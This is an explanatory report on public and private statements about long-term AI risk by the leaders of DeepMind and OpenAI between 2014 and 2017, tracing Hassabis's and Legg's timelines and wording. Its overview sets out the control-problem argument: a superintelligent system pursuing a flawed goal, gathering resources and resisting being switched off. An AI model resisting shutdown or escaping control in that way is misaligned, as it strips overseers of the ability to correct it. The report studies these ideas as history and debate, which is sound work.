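# What the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI said about long-term AI risk, 2014–2017

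## Who led DeepMind and OpenAI, and what risk were they asked about?

DeepMind, in London, and OpenAI, in San Francisco, are artificial intelligence laboratories whose founders wanted from the start to build machines as generally capable as people. Between 2014 and 2017 they told interviewers, audiences and blog readers that such machines could be dangerous, but usually added that the danger was far off or that competent people were already working on it. Lawyers, biographers and the founders themselves have since published a good deal of what the founders wrote and said in private, which can now be compared with their public statements.

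Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis, a chess prodigy turned neuroscientist, was chief executive. Legg, whom the trade site MrWeb described as a researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, was chief scientist, and Suleyman, an entrepreneur, ran the applied side. Google bought the company in January 2014. The news agency AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited reports of a price between $400 million and $500 million. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave a higher figure and, like several outlets, dated the founding to 2011. City A.M. also said the team would report to Jeff Dean, a senior fellow at Google, under the oversight of Alan Eustace, a senior vice president. After the sale, the three founders made any public statements about the dangers of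 AI as Google employees.

Almost two years later, on 11 December 2015, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in a post on behalf of the company (OpenAI, 2015). It was a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Sutskever, until then a research scientist at Google, became research director. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, became OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, and the announcement named no chief executive. Altman's main job was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches young companies, and Fortune (2015) introduced him as a backer from there in its report on the launch. He became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, was the most outspoken of the group on AI risk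 and later sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI.

### The argument about machines beyond human control

Both laboratories hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Hassabis named AGI as his aim on stage in San Francisco in August 2010, according to a profile excerpted in the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google*. Brockman and Sutskever used the term "human-level AI" in the OpenAI announcement to mean much the same thing.

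The kind of AI that raised long-term concerns did not yet exist. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker report, Khatchadourian (2015) described Hassabis presenting DeepMind's work at the Royal Society in London. His system had taught itself to play a series of Atari video games, several of them at a superhuman level. It still failed badly at tasks of the sort a five-year-old can manage, when they required long-range planning or knowledge about the world.

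Most of the worry was about what might follow AGI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of how it might arise. He reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would be better designers still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence so quickly that people have little time to notice a problem and fix it.

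The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a further reason to expect a short gap. He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a dull person and a genius are almost identical, so a machine that matches the first may need very little more to match the second. Progress could look slow and harmless until researchers were one step from something radically smarter than themselves. But chess suggests a longer gap, because programs took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone, as the charity evaluator GiveWell observed in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

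The argument is that a superintelligent machine could do harm without malice, by pursuing the goal its designers gave it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. A capable enough system will therefore tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever its goal. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI told to maximise a factory's output of paperclips converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. GiveWell added that the machine in this story may understand what its designers wanted and still pursue the flawed goal they programmed.

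People can find and correct a flaw in an ordinary machine, but they may not get the chance with a system that is better than they are at strategy, persuasion and computer security. Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the task of making a superintelligent machine do what humans want, and he worried that solving it would take longer than building the machine.

GiveWell listed reasons to doubt every step of this argument. Advanced AI might stay narrow, able to analyse scientific papers, for example, but not to strategise. It might not be an agent that chooses actions to serve a goal. It might set its own reward to the maximum and do nothing else of note. Superior intelligence might also confer less power than the argument requires, though GiveWell thought this unlikely. GiveWell still concluded that the risk was plausible enough, and the stakes high enough, to justify preparing for it.

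Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for dangers that threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He counts all the future lives that such a disaster would prevent, an enormous number. Khatchadourian reports one sketch in which Bostrom imagines a future full of digital minds and gives it a one per cent chance. On those assumptions, cutting the chance of such a disaster by just one in a hundred billion billion would do as much good as saving a hundred billion billion lives today.

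Bostrom's calculation makes the lab leaders' statements harder to interpret, even if one rejects it. Someone who says AGI is decades away may find his reasoning persuasive and still think safety research is urgent, or may find it silly and mean that nobody needs to bother yet.

A laboratory head who said "decades" in 2015 was giving an ordinary timeline, the field's word for an estimate of when AGI will arrive. In a poll of AI researchers that Bostrom ran, the median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050. Richard Sutton, a much-cited computer scientist, estimated a 25 per cent chance by 2030. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning then working at Google, told Bostrom at the Royal Society meeting that he expected it no sooner than 2070.

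### Why reporters began asking in 2014

These ideas had circulated for years among futurists and a few philosophers, and most AI researchers had ignored them. Within a few months in 2014, the ideas reached the newspapers, mainly through people who did not build AI.

On 1 May Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in The Independent prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They wrote that AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the question. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer and became a best-seller, helped by Musk, who tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

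Musk went further at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 October. Kedmey's (2014) *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* reported that he said "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" and called for international regulation. The longer quotation in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) is a little softer. Musk was answering a question from the audience, and he began "If I were to guess" before naming AI as probably the biggest existential threat. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in answer to a question about the software that helped him speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also gave the view of Rollo Carpenter, who had built a chatbot, that people would stay in charge "for a decently long time".

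AI researchers usually responded to warnings about long-term risk with impatience. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Khatchadourian quotes another leading researcher who compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. DeepMind's founders were an exception. They were technical insiders who openly wanted to build AGI, and they had just sold their company to Google on terms that included an ethics board. This gave anyone writing about Hawking's warning an obvious reason to contact them.

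### The open letter of January 2015

The first statement on long-term AI risk that several of these leaders signed together was an open letter that came out of a closed-door conference in Puerto Rico. The conference ran from 3 to 5 January 2015, according to a participant's notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's group at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation whose founders included Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, hosted it. Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, had also invested in DeepMind. Galef (2015) announced the letter for the Future of Life Institute on 11 January, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

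The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mildly worded. The signatories observe that AI is progressing steadily and could help to end disease and poverty. They recommend more research on making it "robust and beneficial", to gain the benefits while "avoiding potential pitfalls". The plainest sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "extinction", "superintelligence" or "existential". Loss of control appears in a longer research agenda attached to the letter, as one of many items ranging from economics to computer security.

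Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman were among the first to sign the open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories at that point and singled out the three DeepMind founders. Musk also signed, as did Sutskever, who was then a Google researcher, eleven months before OpenAI existed. Altman and Brockman are not among the prominent signatories on the institute's page or the earliest ones in the *AI Magazine* reprint. Their absence is weak evidence about their views, since nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the reprint went to press and the magazine printed only the earliest names. Altman published far blunter views on his own blog within weeks.

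A signature on this letter reveals little about the signer's views. Etzioni signed it, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about exactly the scenario that Etzioni mocked. GiveWell admitted that it could not tell how far the signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control in particular. It added that if they had not meant to, people well placed to examine the question were failing to do so. The letter is an early example of what can be called guarded acknowledgment, in which someone grants that a risk is real but limits the claim. The signatories limited theirs by choosing words that almost any researcher could accept.

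Journalists made the open letter sound more dramatic than it was. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) described a pledge to keep AI from growing beyond human control, but the letter contains no such pledge. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* correctly said that nobody was asking for a ban, but it also said the signatories called for "responsible oversight", when they recommended research.

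### Public statements, private records and later accounts

Press reports of this sort are one problem with using the leaders' public statements (interviews, talks, posts and letters) from 2014–2017 as evidence. A bigger problem is that the leaders knew their audience included researchers they wanted to recruit and, for Hassabis and his colleagues, their employer. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Public statements show what the leaders were willing to have quoted much more reliably than how worried they were.

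The private record consists of emails, diaries and internal documents that people wrote at the time and that later became public. It can add simple facts to the public record. The launch post gives OpenAI's job titles, and an email in the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that, as of 20 November 2015, the planned board was Altman, Musk and Sutskever, with two outsiders to join later. But most of the published emails come from Musk's lawsuit, in which each side had a case to make. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* is a selection that OpenAI, a party to the dispute, published on its own website with some passages blacked out. The lawsuit also means that the record covers OpenAI more than DeepMind, whose founders were not parties to it. An email also doesn't reliably show what its writer thought, and Altman, for example, was writing to Musk,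 whose money and name he wanted.

Participants and biographers also described the period years afterwards. Their accounts can cover conversations that nobody wrote down, but they are influenced by knowledge of how things turned out. By the time Tech Brew published *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), OpenAI had a capped-profit arm and a partnership with Microsoft, and Brockman was talking about GPT-3, a language model it had begun to sell that summer. Five years earlier he had co-signed an announcement that presented freedom from financial return as the point of the enterprise. The profile that places Hassabis on stage in 2010 has a similar weakness, because it was written after Google had paid hundreds of millions for DeepMind. It describes him stalling before the word "AGI", as though he had just realised the size of his ambition. That may be why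 he stalled, or he may have been a nervous speaker.

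## What did Demis Hassabis say in public about the danger?

For most of this period, Hassabis answered questions about long-term risk by saying that human-level AI was decades away and that people should start discussing it now. He said this to reporters, television executives and a lecture audience in Oxford, at times in nearly the same words. In January 2017, on a panel about superintelligence, he went further and described how competition between laboratories could lead them to cut corners on safety.

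Blogs and aggregator sites have copied many of his remarks. Two of the best known first appeared in MIT Technology Review and one in Bloomberg. The copying matters most for a claim about Stephen Hawking, because its strongest version is a reporter's paraphrase.

### Atari games and a generation of work

MIT Technology Review profiled Hassabis in 2014, after Google bought DeepMind, and 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* quoted the passage on risk. Hassabis said that he and others at Google needed to be "cognizant of" the possible downsides of advanced AI. He laughed and pointed out that DeepMind was "still playing Atari games", then added that it was "on the first rungs of the ladder". He gave no timeline, but the reporter guessed that he expected fast progress, since he was already setting up an ethics board.

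DeepMind's three founders gave a timescale in an essay for Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and writers. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) said they had long argued that everyone should think "very seriously" about AI safety and ethics. They rejected the belief that human-level AI was just around the corner ("It's not") and attributed the doomsday images in the media partly to Hollywood. They said the remaining technical problems would take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field time to work on safety. A generation is perhaps 25 or 30 years, rather less than Hassabis usually suggested when he spoke. The founders had time to choose their words, so the essay is better evidence of the position they wanted to hold than an answer given on the spot.

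At a news conference in early 2015, Hassabis said that DeepMind was "many, many decades away" from "any kind of technology that we need to worry about", but that it was "good to start the conversation now" because people could use any powerful technology for good or bad. TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers* quoted him without naming the event or the outlet that first reported it.

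### The BBC interview, phrase by phrase

Hassabis gave a fuller answer to the BBC in September 2015. Ahmed, in *Google's Demis Hassabis*, presented it as a response to the warnings from Musk and Hawking. In the main sentence of his answer, Hassabis guardedly acknowledged the danger.

Hassabis began by saying that "there are valid concerns". This was a real concession in 2015, when a leading researcher compared the whole subject to overpopulation on Mars. But Hassabis did not name the concerns. He may have been including Hawking's fear that AI might end mankind, or he may have meant only the milder worry about irresponsible use that he had mentioned a moment earlier.

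He went on to say that the concerns "should be discussed and debated now", but he did not ask anyone to fund research, publish safety plans or slow down. He also did not say who should discuss them. Earlier in the interview he had put the responsibility on developers, "us and other companies and universities", and had mentioned academics at MIT, Cambridge and Oxford, so he probably had specialists in mind more than governments or the public.

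"Now" meant "decades before there's anything" of "any potential consequence or power that we need to worry about". Taken literally, Hassabis's words ruled out serious harm from weaker systems during those decades, as well as the arrival of AGI. "Anything we need to worry about" may have been shorthand for machines that outgrow human control, since he was responding to fears about those. But he had used the same sweeping phrase at the news conference, and he used a similar one the following March.

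Hassabis ended the sentence with "so we have the answers in place well ahead of time". With most technologies, people learn from accidents and fix things afterwards. By wanting the answers decades early, he seems to accept at least part of Bostrom's argument that people may get no second chance. He also assumed, without giving reasons, that the answers exist and that a few decades is long enough to find them.

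Hassabis said he worried about "unintended things - something you might have missed", rather than people who build weapons on purpose. That worry is close to the paperclip story. He also said that AI could do harm if people used it irresponsibly, and the BBC put "misuse of artificial intelligence" in its headline. He called *Terminator* "extremely unrealistic", and few people worried about superintelligence would have disagreed.

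He also told Ahmed that it was "much too early to think about regulation". He said researchers first had to work out how to build what he called goal systems, and "what values should the machines have". He expected them to do so over the next decade, and regulators could then work from the results. This argument for delaying regulation is the nearest he came in 2015 to describing the control problem.

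### The same line for general audiences

Hassabis gave a public lecture at the British Museum on 4 November 2015 to an audience that included many television people. According to *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015), he said that human-level AI was "many decades away" but that "we should start the debate now". When someone in the audience asked whether humanity was finished once the genie was out of the bottle, Hassabis agreed that there were "big issues". He added that current problems were "much more prosaic" and that it was easy to get carried away with science-fiction scenarios.

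He was more concrete that evening about DeepMind's own conduct. He said the company had ruled out military and intelligence applications, and that it had joined Google partly because senior people there liked the idea of an ethics committee. Another questioner asked whether he worried about published code falling into the wrong hands. He replied that DeepMind published almost everything but might not always do so, and would have to decide case by case. He didn't say what kind of result he would hold back. Still, he was admitting that a laboratory might one day have to change its behaviour because of what it had made, which he rarely did with general audiences.

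Sixteen weeks later he used the same line in a lecture in Oxford, saying that human-level AI was "decades away" and that "we should start the debate now". The transcript published by the University of Oxford (2016) lacks the "many" he had earlier put before "decades", but it is automatic and garbles other words in the same sentence, so the missing word is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. In the transcript, his remarks on ethics take about twelve seconds of a roughly fifty-minute talk. He spent most of the rest on DeepMind's methods and its two-step mission to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

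He put rough numbers on "many decades" in an interview with Jack Clark, then a reporter at Bloomberg. Hassabis thought "full AI" might come "within our natural lifetimes" or in the next generation's, and he would be surprised if it took more than 100 years. Afflictor's blog post *I'd Be Surprised If It Took More Than, Let's Say, 100 Years* reproduces part of the interview without a date. The text dates from August 2015 at the earliest, because an editorial note in it calls Eric Schmidt the executive chairman of Alphabet, the parent company Google announced that month. Hassabis was 39 in the autumn of 2015, so his natural lifetime would run to the 2050s or 2060s, which puts his guess close to the median of 2050 in Bostrom's poll, or somewhat later.

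Clark then asked Hassabis what would happen if he built a superintelligence, and whether he would give it to the United Nations. Hassabis said there should be "scrutiny and checks and balances", and that control of the technology "should belong to the world". His employer would have owned the machine, and he did not explain how the world would come to control it. He said people still needed to think about that.

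The press was by now treating control as the obvious question to ask him. Clemency Burton-Hill's profile in The Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, appeared eight days before the Oxford lecture. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Hassabis, by Pablo, *Demis Hassabis*, gives its title as *The superhero of artificial intelligence: can this genius keep it in check?*

### AlphaGo and the conversation with Hawking

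AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016. Byford interviewed Hassabis for The Verge the morning after the first win. The interview, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, covered games, phones, robots and the health service, but danger never came up directly. Near the end, Byford asked what Hassabis expected in the far future and mentioned that people's imaginations go to "pretty wild sci-fi places". Hassabis replied that he was excited about AI helping scientists, and imagined a program finding a new particle in CERN's data. Byford had not asked about risk, so it would be unfair to call the answer evasive, but the question gave Hassabis an opening to raise it.

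MIT Technology Review ran a second long profile that month, written by Tom Simonite according to Guess, who quoted its opening for the trade site Dataversity. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post (pbokelly, 2016), reproduces the passage on risk. Hassabis said DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethical advice when they planned experiments, because "we're nowhere near anything we would be worried about."

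He said this in the same month as a result that most specialists had not expected so soon. In Oxford he had said that AlphaGo's earlier win against a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, came about a decade sooner than many experts had predicted. In public he neither brought his forecast for AGI forward nor sounded less sure of it, though a surprise of that size might have led him to do either. He had a respectable reason, because Go is a closed game in which both players see the whole board. He told Byford that games with hidden information, such as StarCraft, were harder for computers, and in Oxford he had said that full intelligence would need further advances, for example in memory.

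Simonite also wrote in his profile that Hassabis noted "with satisfaction" that Hawking had stopped warning that AI could wipe out humans since the two men met. He added that Musk had received an "anti-pep talk" too. The Hawking remark is Simonite's summary, and Hassabis's own account is milder. At the British Museum four months earlier, Hassabis had said that he'd had a long chat with Hawking, who was "quite reassured" after they talked about how DeepMind was approaching the problem, so the meeting took place before November 2015. Either Hassabis had grown more confident about the meeting's effect by the spring, or Simonite overstated his claim.

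Hassabis may have been right that Hawking had gone quiet about the danger by March 2016, but he was wrong if he thought he had changed Hawking's mind. In November 2017, *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017), on the technology site The Next Web, still reported both his hope and his fear. Hassabis's talk with Musk doesn't seem to have changed Musk's mind either. Musk was still speaking of the end of civilisation when the two shared a stage in 2017.

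The accounts of the meeting come from Hassabis, who told the story again in *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. At the British Museum he said that Hawking felt better after hearing the specifics, but he did not say what they were. Hawking was a physicist, so his relief would show only that DeepMind's plans sounded sensible to an intelligent outsider, not that they would work.

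### How he limited the claim

Hassabis said the danger was decades away in nearly every statement he made between early 2015 and February 2016. This was a common forecast at the time, and he may well have believed it. It reassures people only if they also believe that nothing short of AGI is dangerous and that the remaining decades are enough to prepare. He asserted the first of these claims more than once but never defended the second.

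Hassabis compared AI to "any powerful technology", or used very similar words, in the Edge essay, at the news conference, to the BBC, at the British Museum and in Oxford. By making the comparison he granted that AI can do harm, but it leaves out Bostrom's worry that AI, unlike a power station, might resist being switched off. Hassabis also dropped the comparison when it became inconvenient. In an article, Ahmed compared AI development to embryology, which governments regulate, and Hassabis answered that AI was "not as simple" because it was harder to define what would be regulated. He can consistently hold that AI needs care like other technologies and is harder than most to write rules for. But he made the first point in all his speeches, and the second when he was explaining why governments should wait.

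Hassabis also changed the subject, less obviously, when he used phrases such as "used for good or bad". Hawking and his co-authors had asked whether anyone can control AI in the long run, but describing AI as something people use for good or bad assumes that they control it. When Clark asked about superintelligence, Hassabis talked about who should own it and who should benefit, and took for granted that somebody would be in charge. He often spoke this way, but not always. He told the BBC that he worried more about unintended effects than about weapons.

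The ethics board allowed Hassabis to say that someone was already working on the danger. The writer at 9to5Google found the fears of Musk and Hawking "chilling" and thought it "slightly reassuring" that Google was taking the matter seriously. But in September 2015, some twenty months after the sale, Hassabis told the BBC that Google was still setting up the board. By March 2016 DeepMind had an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, who by Hassabis's account were mostly getting up to speed. He told Simonite that he would probably release their names "shortly". He was also trying to set up an external board that several companies would share.

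Hassabis often talked about the benefits of AI as well, usually in medicine, climate and basic science. His argument, which he made in Oxford, was that diseases, economies and the climate might be too complicated for even an Einstein to master in one lifetime, and that solving intelligence could be a better route to solving everything else. If he was right, delaying AI would mean more deaths, and anyone who wants to slow down has to weigh those deaths against the risk. Hassabis did not do this in public. He spent most of his time on the benefits and only a sentence or two on the risk, which shows what he wanted his audiences to remember but not how worried he was.

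### The Asilomar panel

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. The programme in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, shows Hassabis giving a talk on 7 January and sitting on two panels. The second panel was about superintelligence and included Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and Stuart Russell. The institute posted recordings only where the speaker approved, so his remarks there are public statements, even though he made them to specialists.

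The moderator, Max Tegmark, first asked for quick answers. According to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, every panellist agreed that superintelligence was possible. Asked whether it would happen, all said yes except Bostrom, who said "probably", and Musk, who was joking. Sam Harris, a writer with a degree in neuroscience, added that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event would prevent it. Hassabis, whose earlier forecasts had been about human-level AI, accepted here that machines would go beyond it.

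Harris also criticized the reassurance that Hassabis had been offering for two years, though he did not direct the point at Hassabis. In remarks that Big Think reported, Harris said people find it consoling to hear that AGI is 50 or 100 years away, but that this comfort depends on assuming "you know how long it will take to build this safely". If safety takes 60 years of work and AGI takes 50, even a date 50 years away is too soon. This does not refute Hassabis, who had always said that people should start now, but it shows that his answer lacked any estimate of how long the safety work would take.

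When the panel asked which problem to tackle first, Hassabis named "the coordination problem", according to a partial transcription in Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety work because it adds nothing to a system's abilities and may hold it back. He thought this would be hard to prevent, especially between governments. He suggested that the most capable developers should agree on safety procedures, or perhaps on spending about three years verifying a system. He also said that people had not thought enough about how many such systems there should be and who would set their goals.

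The transcription has obvious typing errors, and the association probably misunderstood the panel when it wrote in its introduction that all the panellists thought superintelligence might be only years or a decade away. Marketing AI Institute reports that Tegmark asked how long superintelligence would take to arrive after human-level AI, and that the panellists' answers ranged from days to years. Those answers don't cover how long human-level AI itself would take, so they are not evidence that Hassabis had abandoned his estimate of "decades".

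His remarks on racing are still a departure. The ethics board and the comparison with other technologies both suggest that a company can deal with the problem by acting responsibly. In a race, a careful laboratory may lose to a careless one, and its ethics board can't prevent that. Hassabis was describing a danger that came from people in his own position, a year after OpenAI had set up as a rival to DeepMind.

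### Whether his wording changed

Hassabis's public statements about the danger hardly changed from early 2015 to March 2016. He said it was "many, many decades", "many decades" or "decades" away, or that DeepMind was "nowhere near" it, and he usually added that the debate should begin now. The differences between these phrases are too small to support any conclusion.

Hassabis may have spoken differently in January 2017 more because of the question than because his opinion had changed. Tegmark's panel discussed what should happen "if we succeed in building human-level AGI", so he could not answer by saying that AGI is far away. When Clark asked him much the same thing for Bloomberg about a year earlier, Hassabis had also dropped the timeline and talked about checks, balances and who should be in control. He seems to have had views about governing very powerful AI all along, and shared them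 when someone asked him to suppose that he had already built it. Most reporters asked him whether people should be afraid. The specialist audience at Asilomar probably helped too, since nobody there needed calming down.

He has since become much more direct. In November 2022 he told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalled that he also compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. Six months later he said human-level AI could be "just a few years" away, as Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*. At Stanford in May 2026 he compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change, whereas he had once compared it to any powerful technology. According to The Stanford Daily's *Google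 DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026), he also said the public is "right to be concerned" and called for more international coordination on regulation within five to ten years.

Much of this is what one would expect from someone who saw the technology improve faster than he had predicted, but one later remark is harder to reconcile with what he said in 2015. On The Big Interview, about fifteen years after DeepMind's founding, the host described the company's goal as a 20-year mission and asked whether it was on track. Hassabis said that it was "pretty much dead on track" and gave AGI a 50 per cent chance within five to ten years. A 20-year mission that began in 2010 would end in 2030, fifteen years after he told the British Museum audience that human-level AI was "many decades away".

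The host supplied the figure of 20 years, and a chief executive has good reason to agree that his company is on schedule. Hassabis could also have aimed for 2030 while thinking 2060 more likely. But Legg, his chief scientist, was openly giving a much nearer date, so Hassabis must have known that a serious person might expect AGI within twenty years, yet he told the public only about the distant date.

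## How did Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman differ from Hassabis?

Legg expected human-level AI much sooner than Hassabis said in public, and he had called AI the biggest danger of the century. He said so before Google bought DeepMind, to small audiences who already cared about the subject, and he seldom spoke to reporters afterwards. Suleyman spoke to reporters more often and told them that existential risk was distracting people from more pressing problems.

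### Legg's Halloween lecture

In 2008 Legg finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. It won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 31 October 2009 he lectured on the same subject at Birkbeck College in London. Legg's summary of the talk, which Wood (2009) used to advertise it in *Machine super intelligence*, is mostly about how to define and build intelligence. Its last item is the question "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?"

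Legg came to that question on the last of his 43 slides, which he called "the Halloween Scenario". David Wood, who chaired the meeting, described the slide two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009). Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second. He also assumed that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, a type of many-layered neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. But nobody would have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning a way to keep a machine safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

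This adds a date to Bostrom's worry about the control problem. Wood added that superintelligence might then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results, though that may be his own interpretation. He also thought it would be reckless to hope that AGI would take longer. Five years later Legg put his name to the Edge essay, which claimed that the field had a generation to work on safety.

Legg still pursued AGI after the lecture, co-founding DeepMind the next year. A comment he posted online shortly beforehand may explain why. He suggested a parent organisation that would back several AGI teams and work on general safety ideas in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the focus would switch to making its design as safe as possible. The plan depends on someone recognising when a team has reached that point and on the team being willing to slow down.

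### The forecasts

In December 2009 Legg predicted human-level AI between 2025 and 2028. He gave a 90 per cent interval of 2018 to 2036, according to Al Fin (2009) in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*.

Legg gave fuller answers in 2011 to Alexander Kruel, who was emailing researchers questions about AI risk for LessWrong, a community blog. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, reprints the standard email, in which Kruel told the experts that he was not a journalist and wanted to learn what academics thought. Legg gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

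On the last day of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction for AGI unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mode (the most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Counting from the end of 2011, this implies even odds of AGI by about 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by about 2036. He had given Kruel 2050 as the date for a 90 per cent chance, 14 years later. Although his central estimate was steady, he had no settled view of how late AGI might arrive.

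He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all learned, and would solve simple, unfamiliar problems.

In early 2015, Hassabis was telling the public that DeepMind was "many, many decades away" from anything worrying. The date by which Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving was then 13 years away. The two forecasts are barely compatible, because Legg allowed a one-in-ten chance that AGI would come after 2050. But the timeline Hassabis presented as the normal expectation was close to the longest that Legg, his chief scientist, thought likely.

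The two men may have disagreed, or Legg may have become less optimistic by 2015, when he signed the essay about a generation of work. If he did, he later returned to his earlier view. He explained why he expected AGI around 2028 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he still gave a 50 per cent chance by that year. He has kept the date partly by applying it to a modest definition, "minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI three to six years after that.

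Kruel also asked what would show that human-level AI was less than five years away. Legg found the question difficult, but said "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw input and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's Atari system partly met the first condition but not the second, and Hassabis cited it in 2014 as a reason for calm.

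### "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

Legg's estimate of the risk of extinction is easy to misquote. Kruel asked him how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI". Legg first said that the answer depended on definitions, because extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he said "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Kruel assumed in his question that the AI had been built badly, and Legg did not say whether he assumed this too. If he did, his overall estimate of the risk would be lower.

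Legg thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently".

When Kruel asked whether AI outweighed other existential risks, Legg called it "my number 1 risk for this century". He put an engineered pathogen a close second, but admitted that he knew little about pathogens. Kruel's note had asked for the biggest risk if nobody did anything to reduce it, so Legg was ranking the risks on that assumption, not predicting a catastrophe.

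Legg was also less sure of a hard takeoff than many people who worried about AI. He thought the human team behind a human-level system would probably make it much more capable first, and that the machine might then improve itself. He thought that stage could be very fast, or impossible if extra computing power brought sharply diminishing returns.

When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before they built AGI, Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he thought abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". This gave him a reason to build first even if the danger was near. But if safety research needs a working AGI to be solid, it may come too late, which was the problem with the Halloween Scenario.

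Legg told Kruel that awareness of the risk was too low, but he was wary of raising it because if mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies and governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Hassabis described a similar danger at Asilomar in 2017.

### How the press used the interview

Google's purchase of DeepMind drew press attention to these answers. Bosker (2014), in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, covered them in The Huffington Post within days of the sale. The version in NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014) opens by saying that Legg's prediction better suited "a ranting survivalist" than a prize-winning computer scientist. It quotes his remark that human extinction will probably occur eventually and that technology will likely play a part, but omits his next sentence, which distinguished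 between a year and a million years. It also omits his uncertainty about the odds.

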